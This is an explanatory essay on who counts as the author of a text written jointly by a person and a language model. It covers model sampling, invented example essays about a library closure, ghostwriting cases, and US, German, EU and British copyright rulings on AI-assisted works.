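# Who is the author of a text written by a person and a language model

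## What each side contributes, and what the word "author" can mean

A co-written text is one whose wording or content comes partly from a person and partly from a language model, a program that produces text by computing how a passage is likely to continue. The model's contribution can range from moving two commas in an essay to writing all of it from a one-line instruction. Copyright law, the philosophy of authorship and the rules of scientific publishing each have a test for who counts as the author, and the tests can give different answers for the same essay.

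Newspapers already print many such texts. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. It flagged about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news articles, and it labelled most of those flagged opinion pieces "mixed". Two members of the team, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, built the detector, so the results call for some care. Still, it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot. The bigger limitation for questions of authorship is that "mixed" means only that some passages look human and others look machine-made. Nobody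 can tell from the label what the person did and what the model did.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. Then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores *z* are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The probability of each word is

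$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which comes to 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". So "cat" is the likeliest continuation, but about one run in three goes another way.

Engineers can adjust how likely the model is to draw a lower-scoring token by dividing every score by a number, the temperature, before computing the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. Engineers could also have the model take the top token every time, but according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the text is more varied and closer to human language when the model sometimes takes another. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the prose as stilted when the temperature is too low and as near-nonsense when it is too high.

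Small early differences grow, because each draw depends on all the earlier ones. A story in which the dog chased a ball soon has little in common with one in which it chased a cat. Suppose two runs of the same prompt had a 99 percent chance of agreeing at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a newspaper opinion piece, the chance of getting the same text twice would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Removing the random draw does not remove quite all the variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that the scores themselves fluctuate between identical requests, partly because successive requests tend to go to different processors.

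A prompt determines which texts are likely, but which of them appears is a matter of chance, so the person who typed the prompt could not have predicted the wording. Because generating another draft takes almost no time or effort, choosing among finished drafts has become an ordinary way to take part in writing, which it never was when each draft took someone a day.

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece from GPT-3, a model made by OpenAI. According to Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece*, Liam Porr, who ran the prompt, generated eight versions because the quality of the model's output varied, and the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined the "most thought-provoking" parts. The Next Web (2020) complained that readers could hardly judge whether the model or the editors were mainly responsible for the result, because the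 *Guardian* had published neither the full outputs nor its edits.

### The contributions, and which of them a model can make

The work of producing a text can be divided into nine contributions: the topic, the claims, the evidence, the structure, the wording, the choice among outputs, the editing, the checking and the approval. The standard psychological account of writing, by Linda Flower and John Hayes, groups most of this work into planning, writing and reviewing, and says that writers constantly move between the three. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, argue that a person who works with a model plans, delegates and reviews, and so becomes an editorial decision maker rather than a writer. They are describing workplace documents such as emails and summaries, but the description also fits much opinion writing.

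However, a model can do the planning and reviewing too. It can propose twenty topics. When it writes an essay, it supplies the claims, structure and wording. It can also rank ten drafts, including its own, and edit the one it ranks first.

The model has been weakest at providing evidence and checking it. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 newspaper articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of them, against 5 in 100 articles labelled human-written. The errors included invented quotations and wrong statistics. Whoever approved these articles for publication had missed the errors too. A model with access to search can now do some checking, such as looking up a figure, and Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, counts such tool use among the main recent extensions of these systems. How well a model checks depends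 on the system and the task.

Approval is harder to assign to the person or the model because it has two parts. One part is releasing the text, which software can do. Russell and colleagues, for example, found a newspaper, the *Argonaut*, that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. The other part is accepting responsibility for the text afterwards, and scientific journals don't list AI systems as authors on the ground that they cannot accept it. People also vary greatly in how well they know the texts they approve. Yukita and colleagues cite an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which students wrote essays with ChatGPT. The students struggled to quote from their own essays, and a few weeks later many could not recall which topic they had chosen.

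### Four essays against closing a library

Four invented examples illustrate the differences. Each is a 1,000-word opinion piece against closing the town library, published in a local newspaper under one resident's name.

The *corrected draft* began as 1,000 words that a retired nurse typed over a weekend. English is her second language, so she asked a model to correct the language and leave the rest alone. It made 62 changes, mostly to articles and verb tenses. She reviewed each one and undid four.

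In the *supplied points* case, a former librarian typed fourteen fragmentary notes, 300 words in all. They included the visitor numbers from the council's budget paper, the story of a neighbour who applied for jobs on the library's computers, and a reply to the objection that everyone has a phone. The model put the notes in order and wrote every sentence. The librarian checked the figures against his notes and sent the piece off unchanged.

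The *picked output* took a shopkeeper twenty minutes. He typed a one-line request for an opinion piece against closing the library, got ten essays, read them all and submitted the seventh without changing a word. He liked its opening, in which a girl does her homework beside the library radiator. The girl does not exist, and he did not check the essay's figure for how many children use the building.

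A teacher and a model passed the *alternating draft* back and forth over thirty turns, each rewriting what the other had left. Her first paragraph is not in the final version. The central argument, that the council would end up paying for study space somewhere else, began as half a sentence in one of the model's turns. She expanded it into a paragraph, the model rewrote that, and she cut the result by half. She read the whole piece twice and approved it, though she could no longer say which sentences were hers.

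| Contribution | Corrected draft | Supplied points | Picked output | Alternating draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | person | person | person | person |
| Claims | person | person | position from the person, reasons from the model | both |
| Evidence | person | person | model | both |
| Structure | person | model | model | both |
| Wording | person, apart from the corrections | model | model | both |
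| Choice among outputs | none | none | person, one of ten | person, turn by turn |
| Editing | model, under the person's review | none | none | both |
| Checking | person | person, figures only | none | person, by rereading |
| Approval | person | person | person | person |

The top and bottom rows, setting the topic and approving the result, are the same for all four essays. Anyone who thinks these two contributions are enough to make someone an author has no reason to tell the essays apart. The essays differ in several ways in the rows in between, which matter if authorship depends on more than topic and approval.

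### Six jobs for one word

Which rows matter depends on why we call someone an author. Klenk notes that doing so identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame, and establishes ownership rights. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, trace some of these uses to different fields. English common law tied authorship to an individual's labour and the text's originality. Journalism and science emphasize responsibility. The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to take responsibility for the accuracy of their work, and the Association for Computing Machinery wants every author of a paper to know of its publication and share responsibility for it.

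In the study of speech, "author" has another meaning. The sociologist Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided the ordinary notion of a speaker into an "animator", who makes the sounds, an "author", who chose the sentiments and the words, and a "principal", whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives the example of a head of state, who is the principal even when a press secretary does the talking and a speechwriter chose the words.

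Co-written texts need a finer division than Goffman's. His "author" selects both the sentiments and the words, and in the supplied points the sentiments came from the librarian and the words from the model. His "principal" also needs splitting, because a newspaper may have to answer in court for a guest column whose view it does not share. That leaves six jobs. An author can be

1. the origin of the words, who chose this wording over another;
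2. the origin of the ideas, who came up with the claims and the reasons for them;
3. the owner of the rights, who may license the text or forbid others to copy it;
4. the recipient of credit, whom readers praise and prize juries reward;
5. the bearer of accountability, who must answer for the text's accuracy, honesty and effects;
6. the person whose view the text states.

When someone writes alone and signs the result, all six usually fall to that person, so there is little reason to distinguish them.

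Ghostwriting separated the words, the ideas, the credit and the responsibility for a text long before language models. John F. Kennedy won a Pulitzer Prize for *Profiles in Courage*, a bestseller of 1956. The historian Herbert Parmet later examined the evidence and concluded, as quoted in *Theodore Sorensen and 'Profiles in Courage'* (McLellan, 2010), that Kennedy had served mainly as an overseer or, more charitably, as "a sponsor and editor". Parmet found that a committee did the research and the tentative drafts, and that Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, provided the literary craftsmanship. If Parmet is right, the words were largely Sorensen's and the ideas came from several people, but Kennedy received the prize and had the duty to defend the book.

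A second case, closer to the library essays, is an opinion piece that *Forbes* ran on its website in 2015 under the name of Henry Miller, a fellow of the Hoover Institution and a vocal supporter of genetically modified crops. Hakim (2017) reported in *Monsanto's Sway Over Research Is Seen in Disclosed Emails* that court documents showed Miller had asked the agricultural company Monsanto for a draft, which the published article largely mirrored. *Forbes* took down everything Miller had written for the site, explaining that contributors sign a contract to disclose conflicts of interest and to publish only "their own original writing" (Retraction Watch, *Unearthed emails*, 2017). Miller disagreed with the removal and said he had no financial connection to Monsanto.

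The byline may well have been accurate about whose view the article stated, since Miller had argued for such crops for years. But it misled readers about where the words came from, and so about who had an interest in them. *Forbes*'s contract covered both, and for most readers the undisclosed interest was probably the worse omission. A contributor who hired a stylist with no stake in the subject would also have broken a rule that covered only original writing.

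*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites work by Paul Formosa and colleagues in which people gave a creator less credit and less responsibility as outside help increased, and this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was an AI. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) adds that literary theory had long regarded authorship as a relation among several parties, so AI mostly makes an existing condition more visible.

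That seems right about the words and the ideas, but the comparison with ghostwriters fails for some of the other jobs. Sorensen, as a person, could have refused the work, sold his rights, asked for his name on the cover or explained himself to a reporter. A model has no rights to sell, since copyright in the United States protects only what a human being created, and no one can hold the model to account. If the signatory of a ghostwritten book didn't write it, the ghostwriter can still answer for it, but there may be no one who can do that for the picked output.

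### What a disclosure could report

A byline could serve six purposes at once as long as readers did not have to say which ones mattered to them. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a technical shortcut forces that choice. In 2011 President Obama authorised the use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, to sign a bill while he was abroad. A 2005 legal opinion had held that a president may delegate the physical act of signing but must make the decision himself. While presidents signed by hand, nobody needed to know whether the signature stood for the physical act or the decision.

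Their other example is the millions of automated comments that reached the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017, during its rulemaking on net neutrality. Automation is mostly a nuisance if public comments matter only for their arguments, but it destroys much of a comment's value if the comment is also evidence that a citizen cared enough to write it. The same distinction applies to a councillor reading the four library essays. If she wants good arguments against the closure, the picked output might serve her as well as any, but if she wants to know how much the residents mind, she learns more from the weekend the nurse spent than from the shopkeeper's twenty minutes.

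*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), an essay about programming, points out that feeling ownership of a work, claiming authorship of it and accepting responsibility for it can be separate judgments. A writer who honestly says "yes, it's mine" may be making only one of these judgments.

A disclosure rule, which requires a person to say whether or how they used AI, could tell readers more than a byline does. So could a provenance record, which is stored evidence of how a text came about, such as an edit history or a chat log. Both are still rare in newspapers. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, Russell and colleagues found that 193 of the writers had disclosed nothing. But a rule that only got more writers to disclose would not help the councillor much, because "The writer used AI" is true of all four library essays. A more useful statement would specify something in particular, such as where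 the words came from, who thought of the arguments, or who will answer for the figure about the children if it is wrong. When these fall to different parties, or to nobody, which of them should a disclosure or a record report?

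## How United States copyright law divides a mixed text

Copyright law deals mainly with one of the six jobs an author can do, which is owning the rights. In the United States, a person can own some of the sentences in a co-written essay, or only their order, while everyone else is free to copy the rest.

To decide what the person owns, a judge or examiner asks whether a human created the material, whether that human contributed expression (particular words in a particular order) or only ideas, and whether the contribution shows a minimum of creativity. Anyone who registers the text must also exclude from the claim any sizeable part that a machine wrote. Copyright exists from the moment someone writes a work down, even without registration. But American authors generally have to register before they can sue a copier, so examiners at the U.S. Copyright Office, who handle about half a million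 applications a year, usually face these questions before a judge does.

### Only a human being can be the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, upheld the refusal for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. She relied on the Copyright Act of 1976 as a whole, under which a copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow or children, and an owner needs a signature to transfer it. She didn't treat any one provision as decisive, and pointed out that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though they could not own their copyrights. But she concluded that the provisions together make sense only if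 authors are human. Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026.

The ruling settles little about co-written texts, because the court held that a model cannot be an author but did not decide when the person using one is. Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court wouldn't consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Office. Millett added that people can hold copyright in works they make with the help of AI, and that disputes over how much the AI contributed were "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case.

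A 1997 case in another federal appeals court comes closer to the problem of text, because it concerned a book whose words supposedly came from "non-human spiritual beings". As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) recounts, the judges held that such a book could qualify for copyright only through "human selection and arrangement of the revelations". They found that people had compiled this one creatively enough to qualify, so copyright covered the compilation but not the messages themselves.

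### Expression, and a little creativity

The Supreme Court set the modern standard of originality in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory. Rural had listed its subscribers' names, towns and numbers alphabetically, and Feist copied many of the listings. The Court held that Rural could not stop the copying because the listings were facts, the alphabetical order was not creative, and the work of collecting the facts, the "sweat of the brow", did not make the directory original. The required level of creativity is "extremely low", and almost any paragraph that a person composes meets it. This requirement matters mostly for smaller contributions, such as correcting a comma or picking one draft out of ten.

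*Feist* also limits copyright to "those components of a work that are original to the author", and this rule lets examiners divide a work. Copyright does not cover ideas or facts, whoever thought of them or found them.

When one party gives instructions and another carries them out, the author is usually whoever turns the idea into words, pictures or code. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers what a program should do and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author of the program. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had given a printer a set of maps and directed in specific detail how to combine them. The printer rescaled the maps and relettered the street names, but the court held that the man could still be the author, because an author may leave "rote or mechanical transcription" to someone else. Much of the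 argument over AI is about whether a model is more like the programmers or the printer.

A language model could also be like a camera. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a lithographic company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no human author. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked Wilde's expression.

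People who claim copyright in AI output cite the case because Sarony was the author of a picture that a machine had made. The Copyright Office cites it for the Court's list of the decisions Sarony made. The Office's reading seems better, since the Court would not have needed the list if operating the camera had been enough to make him the author. Later courts have used the same principle to decide which parts of a photograph the photographer's copyright covers. In a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter outside a church, the judges held that the copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, the clothing or the church.

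### Why a prompt is not enough

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Copyright can protect a sufficiently creative prompt, but that protection does not extend to the output.

The Office illustrated this with a long prompt to Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with detailed instructions about lighting, fog and focus. The resulting picture had the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" specified in the prompt, and an incongruous human hand held the newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size or pose, so the model filled these in. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different cat.

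The US Copyright Office reasons that a prompt conveys ideas and the model determines how to express them. It compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, and says that neither repeated revision nor accepting an output they like makes a person its author. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared the prompter to someone who goes into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if they instruct the model in enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception. The Office accepted that this might become true if later systems gave users more control.

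The variation between runs is the weaker part of the U.S. Copyright Office's case. The Office itself notes that some systems let a user fix the number that starts the random process and get nearly the same picture every time, but doing this gives the user no more control over what is in the picture. The gaps are better evidence because they show how much the person left for the model to decide. With text, a one-line request for an essay leaves nearly every word to the model, while a request to fix the grammar in a 950-word draft leaves hardly any.

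### What a person can still own

The Office recognises three ways to own part of an AI output. One is to give the system a work of one's own that remains perceptible in the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave a system a line drawing of a masked face with roses and asked for a photorealistic version. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still recognisable, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lips or the lighting. It refused another applicant, who had asked a program to redo his photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the output did not clearly show what he had put in. For text, the Office gives the example of a writer who uploads a first-person story and asks for it in the third person. Most of the writer's sentences would survive the conversion, and the writer would keep the copyright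 in them.

A person who creatively modifies the output also owns the copyright in those modifications, but not in the underlying material. The Copyright Office mentions canvas, a ChatGPT feature that lets people edit the model's text, highlight passages for it to work on and request particular changes. Such tools can give a user control over individual elements that a prompt does not, but examiners decide case by case whether the changes are creative enough.

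A person can also select and arrange AI material creatively. Kashtanova had earlier registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book, without saying that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. When the Office found out, it began proceedings to cancel the registration, and in February 2023 it issued a narrower one. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text, which was written without AI, and in the selection and arrangement of the images and text. The new registration excluded the images, despite the "hundreds or thousands" of prompts used to make them.

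*Zarya* was fairly easy to divide, because a person wrote the words and a machine made the pictures. Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words* was harder, because she had used ChatGPT extensively to write it. According to Ars Technica's *Author granted copyright over book with AI-generated text*, she applied in October 2023, the Office refused a week later, and it changed its decision after she appealed. The registration of April 2024, as quoted in The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, covers her "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence", but not the text itself.

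Shupe's copyright covers the order she put the sentences in, but not the sentences themselves. Someone who reprinted the whole novel would be copying her arrangement, while someone who copied a single paragraph would probably be taking nothing she owns. This is an agency's decision and doesn't bind the courts, but it means a long text can have a human author in copyright law even if that person has no claim to any particular sentence in it. An arrangement of only two or three elements is generally too slight for copyright, so the same argument would be harder to make for a very short text.

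### What an applicant must disclaim

Under the 2023 guidance, an applicant must disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it, and briefly describe what the human author contributed. The Office doesn't ask for a list of tools or the exact proportions. It applies the same rule to material from other sources, so someone who registers a new edition of an old novel has to disclaim the novel. Courts presume that the contents of a registration certificate are correct, so without the disclaimer a court would start by presuming that the applicant owned the machine's sentences as well. AI-assisted works can still be registered, and the Office had counted hundreds of these registrations by January 2025 and thousands a year later.

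An applicant who hides the AI material can lose the registration, as Kashtanova nearly did. But the disclosure rule covers only expression. Suppose a writer asks a model for an outline and for every argument in an essay, and then writes all the sentences herself. She would have nothing to disclaim, because the U.S. Copyright Office accepts the use of AI for brainstorming or outlining as long as the writer doesn't incorporate the output. The registration record therefore doesn't reliably show whose ideas a work contains.

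### The dispute over control

The main test of the Office's position is a lawsuit by Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art prize at a state fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how he made it. Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, and each prompt returned four images, or roughly 2,500 in all. He chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. In September 2022 he applied to register the picture as its sole author and didn't mention AI, but the Office already knew from the press that he had used it. The examiner offered to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, but he declined. He also kept his prompts secret, saying that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick.

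Allen asked the court for judgment on 25 August 2025, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. He compared his use of Midjourney to the use of a camera. He argued that he had chosen the scene, the elements and the tone, and refined his idea over 600 times, so the picture reflected his conception just as Sarony's portrait reflected Sarony's. He also argued that chance has never ruled out copyright, relying on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which the judges said that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental line as his own if he likes it.

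The Office replied on 16 January 2026 with a motion for judgment in its favour. It compared Allen to a collector who gives an artist general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas and approves the result, but the artist is still the author. The Office also quoted Midjourney's warnings to users that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. The engraver made the accidental line himself, whereas Allen wanted to adopt lines that Midjourney had made. Allen had conceded something close to this when he wrote that choosing one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

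The Office has the stronger argument about adoption. The dispute over control is harder to judge because nobody outside Allen's side has seen the 624 prompts. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists no decision, and Judge William J. Martinez appears not to have ruled yet. A ruling for the Office might not settle how much control is enough. Allen refused to disclaim any part of the picture, so the judge could find against him simply because some of it was not his.

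Some legal scholars think control is the wrong test. They argue that much creative work is done by trial and error, and that a rule rewarding only those who determined the result in advance discourages experiment. They would require much less for authorship, perhaps only a creative selection. A publishers' association made a similar point to the Office, comparing a person who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the image looks right.

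The U.S. Copyright Office answers that the painter makes every dab. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where the paint would land, but he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body. Allen could only accept or reject each image as a whole. The Office adds that the record contains no evidence that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th.

This reply works against Allen, but it doesn't apply to a conversation with a language model. The model usually continues a text that includes the earlier turns, so what the person wrote in the third turn can still affect the thirtieth. The person can also type a sentence into the draft and tell the model not to change it. The Office partly allows for this. It says the Allen case does not concern the newer image models, released in 2025, that can edit a picture in stages, and it treats hands-on editing as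 a possible source of copyright.

A writer might give thirty rounds of detailed criticism, such as "cut the second example" or "end on the price of the new car park", without typing a sentence of the essay herself. Like the woman in *Payday*, she has only given directions. But if her directions became so exact that only one wording could satisfy them, the model's role would be like the printer's in *Andrien*, and she ought to own the result. No court has said where the line falls between these two cases for a text, and it would be difficult to draw without seeing the whole exchange.

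### Who owns the four library essays

The nurse owns the copyright in the *corrected draft* because her own sentences are plainly visible in it. The model's corrections are probably too slight for her to have to disclaim.

For the *supplied points*, the librarian gets much less protection than his work would suggest. The visitor numbers are facts and his reply about phones is an idea, so anyone may reuse both. He has a copyright in his 300 words of notes, as far as he phrased them with some creativity, and in any of those phrases that the model carried over into the essay. If the model reworded everything, he owns none of the essay's wording. He could argue that his selection of the fourteen points was creative, but the model arranged them, so his claim is weaker than Shupe's. He would have to disclaim the model's sentences, and he might well be unable to stop another newspaper from reprinting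 the essay.

Nobody holds copyright in the *picked output*, so any other resident could publish the same essay. The shopkeeper's prompt specified a topic and a position, which are ideas, and copyright does not protect ideas. The Copyright Office gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the model decides the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The shopkeeper also read ten essays and chose the seventh, but the Office does not regard selecting a single output as a creative act, however many he read.

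In the *alternating draft*, the teacher owns her surviving sentences, her creative changes to the model's sentences, and probably the arrangement, if the choices that produced it were mostly hers. No one owns the model's sentences, because a model cannot be an author, even jointly with her. The central argument began in one of the model's turns, but anyone would be free to use it even if it had begun in one of hers. The paragraph that states this argument is the hardest part to assign, because she and the model both reworked it. She owns whatever phrases of hers are still recognisable there, and perhaps her cuts if they were creative enough.

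She would only need a short statement excluding the AI-generated text to register the essay. But if someone copied that one paragraph and she sued, the judge would have to find out which of its words were hers. She no longer remembers, so the case could depend on whether she kept the log of the thirty turns.

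## Originality in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, a prompt does not make anyone the author of a model's reply. Other countries are less clear. German judges accept that a prompt could make someone the author, although courts in Munich and Düsseldorf rejected the claims before them in 2026. British law grants copyright even in works that have no human author. A Chinese court has upheld a man's copyright in an image because of the prompts and settings he used to make it.

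### The author's own intellectual creation

The European Union's main copyright directive doesn't say what makes a work original. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, the Court of Justice has therefore had to decide this case by case.

In the leading case on text, *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that copyright covers only what is "its author's own intellectual creation". A single word doesn't qualify, but a writer can be creative through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words. The case concerned a Danish press-monitoring company that scanned newspapers, searched them for customers' keywords and printed each match with the five words on either side. The Court held that even an extract of eleven words could qualify, and left the Danish courts to decide whether these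 extracts did.

If part of a sentence can qualify as original, someone who wrote only a few original sentences of a co-written essay can own those sentences without showing that she wrote the rest. This standard is less helpful to someone who supplied only the content, because the choice, sequence and combination of the words came from the model.

Two years later, in *Painer* (2011), the Court explained how a person can make creative choices when a machine does part of the work. Eva-Maria Painer had taken portraits of a kindergarten child, Natascha Kampusch, who was later kidnapped, and newspapers printed the portraits without Painer's permission. The Court held that a portrait photographer can make "free and creative choices" at several stages and so give the picture her "personal touch". She chooses the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when she takes the picture,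 and the developing technique or software afterwards. The Court did not require her to have foreseen the child's exact expression.

In December 2025 the Court applied the same test to furniture, in the joined cases *Mio* and *konektra*. Useful objects qualify, like any other work, if they reflect their author's free and creative choices, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *CJEU confirms that utilitarian objects are subject to the same originality requirements* (2025). The choices must also bear the imprint of the author's personality, and a person can pick a draft freely without meeting that requirement. The shopkeeper was free to take any of his ten essays, but his reason for taking the seventh, that he liked the girl by the radiator, does not show in the text.

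According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement*, the Court also ruled that someone infringes copyright by recognisably reproducing a work's creative elements, whatever the overall impression. The Court added that the possibility of someone else creating something similar is no reason to refuse protection. So a prompter's claim doesn't fail merely because another person with the same idea might get a similar essay.

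### German rulings on AI output

A man sued an acquaintance for copying three logos he had made with an image generator. He compared himself to a sculptor who carves a statue step by step, checking it against the idea in his head. The Munich District Court dismissed the claim in *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026). It accepted that prompting can make a person an author, even if the creative influence builds up over many prompts. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so strongly that the whole counts as that person's own original creation.

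He had typed only two lines to get an image of a laptop with a law book floating in front of it. For an image of an envelope in front of a building with columns, he had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Most of that prompt was a general request for a design that was "modern, minimal, and distinctly original". The more specific parts left choices to the system: it could show an alert as waves, rays or concentric circles, and add any colours that were suitable. The court considered this no different from a written commission to a human designer, and considered the time he had spent on it irrelevant.

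The last logo, a handshake merged with a bell, is the debatable one. He chose one of four suggestions and then asked for changes, including a darker hand in the suit sleeve and a lighter one without a sleeve "to represent diversity". He also wanted the hands "a bit more filigree" and the bell "more artistic". The court treated these requests as corrections of errors, minor adjustments or open-ended instructions that left the artistic decision to the AI. Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* raises the question of whether another court would have found enough creativity here. The request about skin colour looks like a decision about what the logo should express, and the court dealt with it rather quickly. But almost any bell could be described as "more artistic", and it's hard to identify much in the finished logo that he decided.

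This was a local court, and it suspected that the two men were suing each other partly out of academic interest. But an appeal court in Düsseldorf took much the same view two months later. In that case, someone had used a photograph of a dog reaching for a red toy underwater as the basis for an AI image. According to D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement*, the judges held that the AI image was not itself a work. They said a user could become an author in exceptional cases through sufficiently individual prompts and settings, but not by picking from several suggestions. The photographer lost because the AI image reproduced only the motif of the photograph, not its perspective, framing or lighting.

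Neither court ruled out counting selection as part of a larger creative process, and the Munich court said it might count when combined with sufficiently individual settings. That court's requirement that the prompter's creativity dominate the whole work suits a logo better than an essay. Under *Infopaq*, a writer who dictated the wording of one paragraph should own the copyright in that paragraph even if the model wrote everything else.

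The German case closest to the library essays is about editing. A songwriter said she had written a set of lyrics without AI. A producer then used Suno, a music generator, to turn them into a song. According to Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics*, Suno probably made some small changes to the words. Another artist released two versions of the song. The songwriter sued the distributor, which submitted an expert opinion that AI had written the lyrics.

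The Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled in the lyricist's favour in December 2025. It accepted that inconsistencies in the lyrics strongly suggested AI, but said they could equally be artistic freedom, and it believed her sworn statement. The AI's alterations did not end her copyright as long as the protected parts of her text remained recognisable, and she could stop distribution of the entire song although she owned only the words. The court said it would probably have refused protection if AI had written the lyrics. The ruling was open to appeal, according to The Decoder's *German court says "it's AI" isn't enough to void copyright*.

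According to Hogan Lovells, the court also held that once the distributor had challenged the songwriter's authorship with a serious expert opinion, she had to describe how she had written the lyrics and, if she had used AI, which elements were her own. Anyone who writes a text with a language model might face the same demand. A sworn statement was enough in her case because the proceedings were preliminary and her account was simple, since she said she had written all the lyrics herself.

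### The British rule for works without an author

British courts still apply the European originality test, which the UK adopted as a member of the EU. They previously looked at the author's skill, labour and judgement, a standard that the 1,700-character prompt might have met more easily.

Britain also has its own rule, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, for literary, dramatic, musical or artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The rule treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation, which is shorter than the ordinary term. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the minister responsible, Lord Young, presented the rule as the first copyright legislation in the world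 to deal specifically with AI. The government of the time wanted to encourage investment in products such as weather maps and statistical data, which were then expensive to generate by computer.

It isn't obvious who makes the arrangements for an essay. The government believes that it will usually be the person who typed the prompt. But in *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), a dispute over a pool video game, the High Court held that the author of the images was the game's designer, who had devised its appearance, rules and software. The computer composed each image in response to the player's shots, but the judge held that the player had contributed nothing artistic. On that reasoning, the shopkeeper might correspond to the player, and the company that trained the model to the designer. The government's reading fits a general-purpose model better, since its developer has no particular essay in mind.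 OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs.

Section 9(3) has a deeper problem because it covers only original works. Under the European test, an original work expresses its author's personality through creative choices, but the section applies only when no human author made any. The UK government admits this contradiction but thinks a court would be unlikely to conclude that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. No judge has said what an original work without an author would be.

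The government now proposes to abolish this protection. Such works have become cheap to produce, so the incentive no longer seems necessary, and the government's consultation found little evidence that anyone relies on it. In the online survey, 78 percent of those who answered opposed keeping the protection. Most responses to the consultation came from the creative industries, and many of the responses were based on template letters, but AI companies also showed little interest in defending the protection. Human authors would keep their copyright in works they make with AI assistance.

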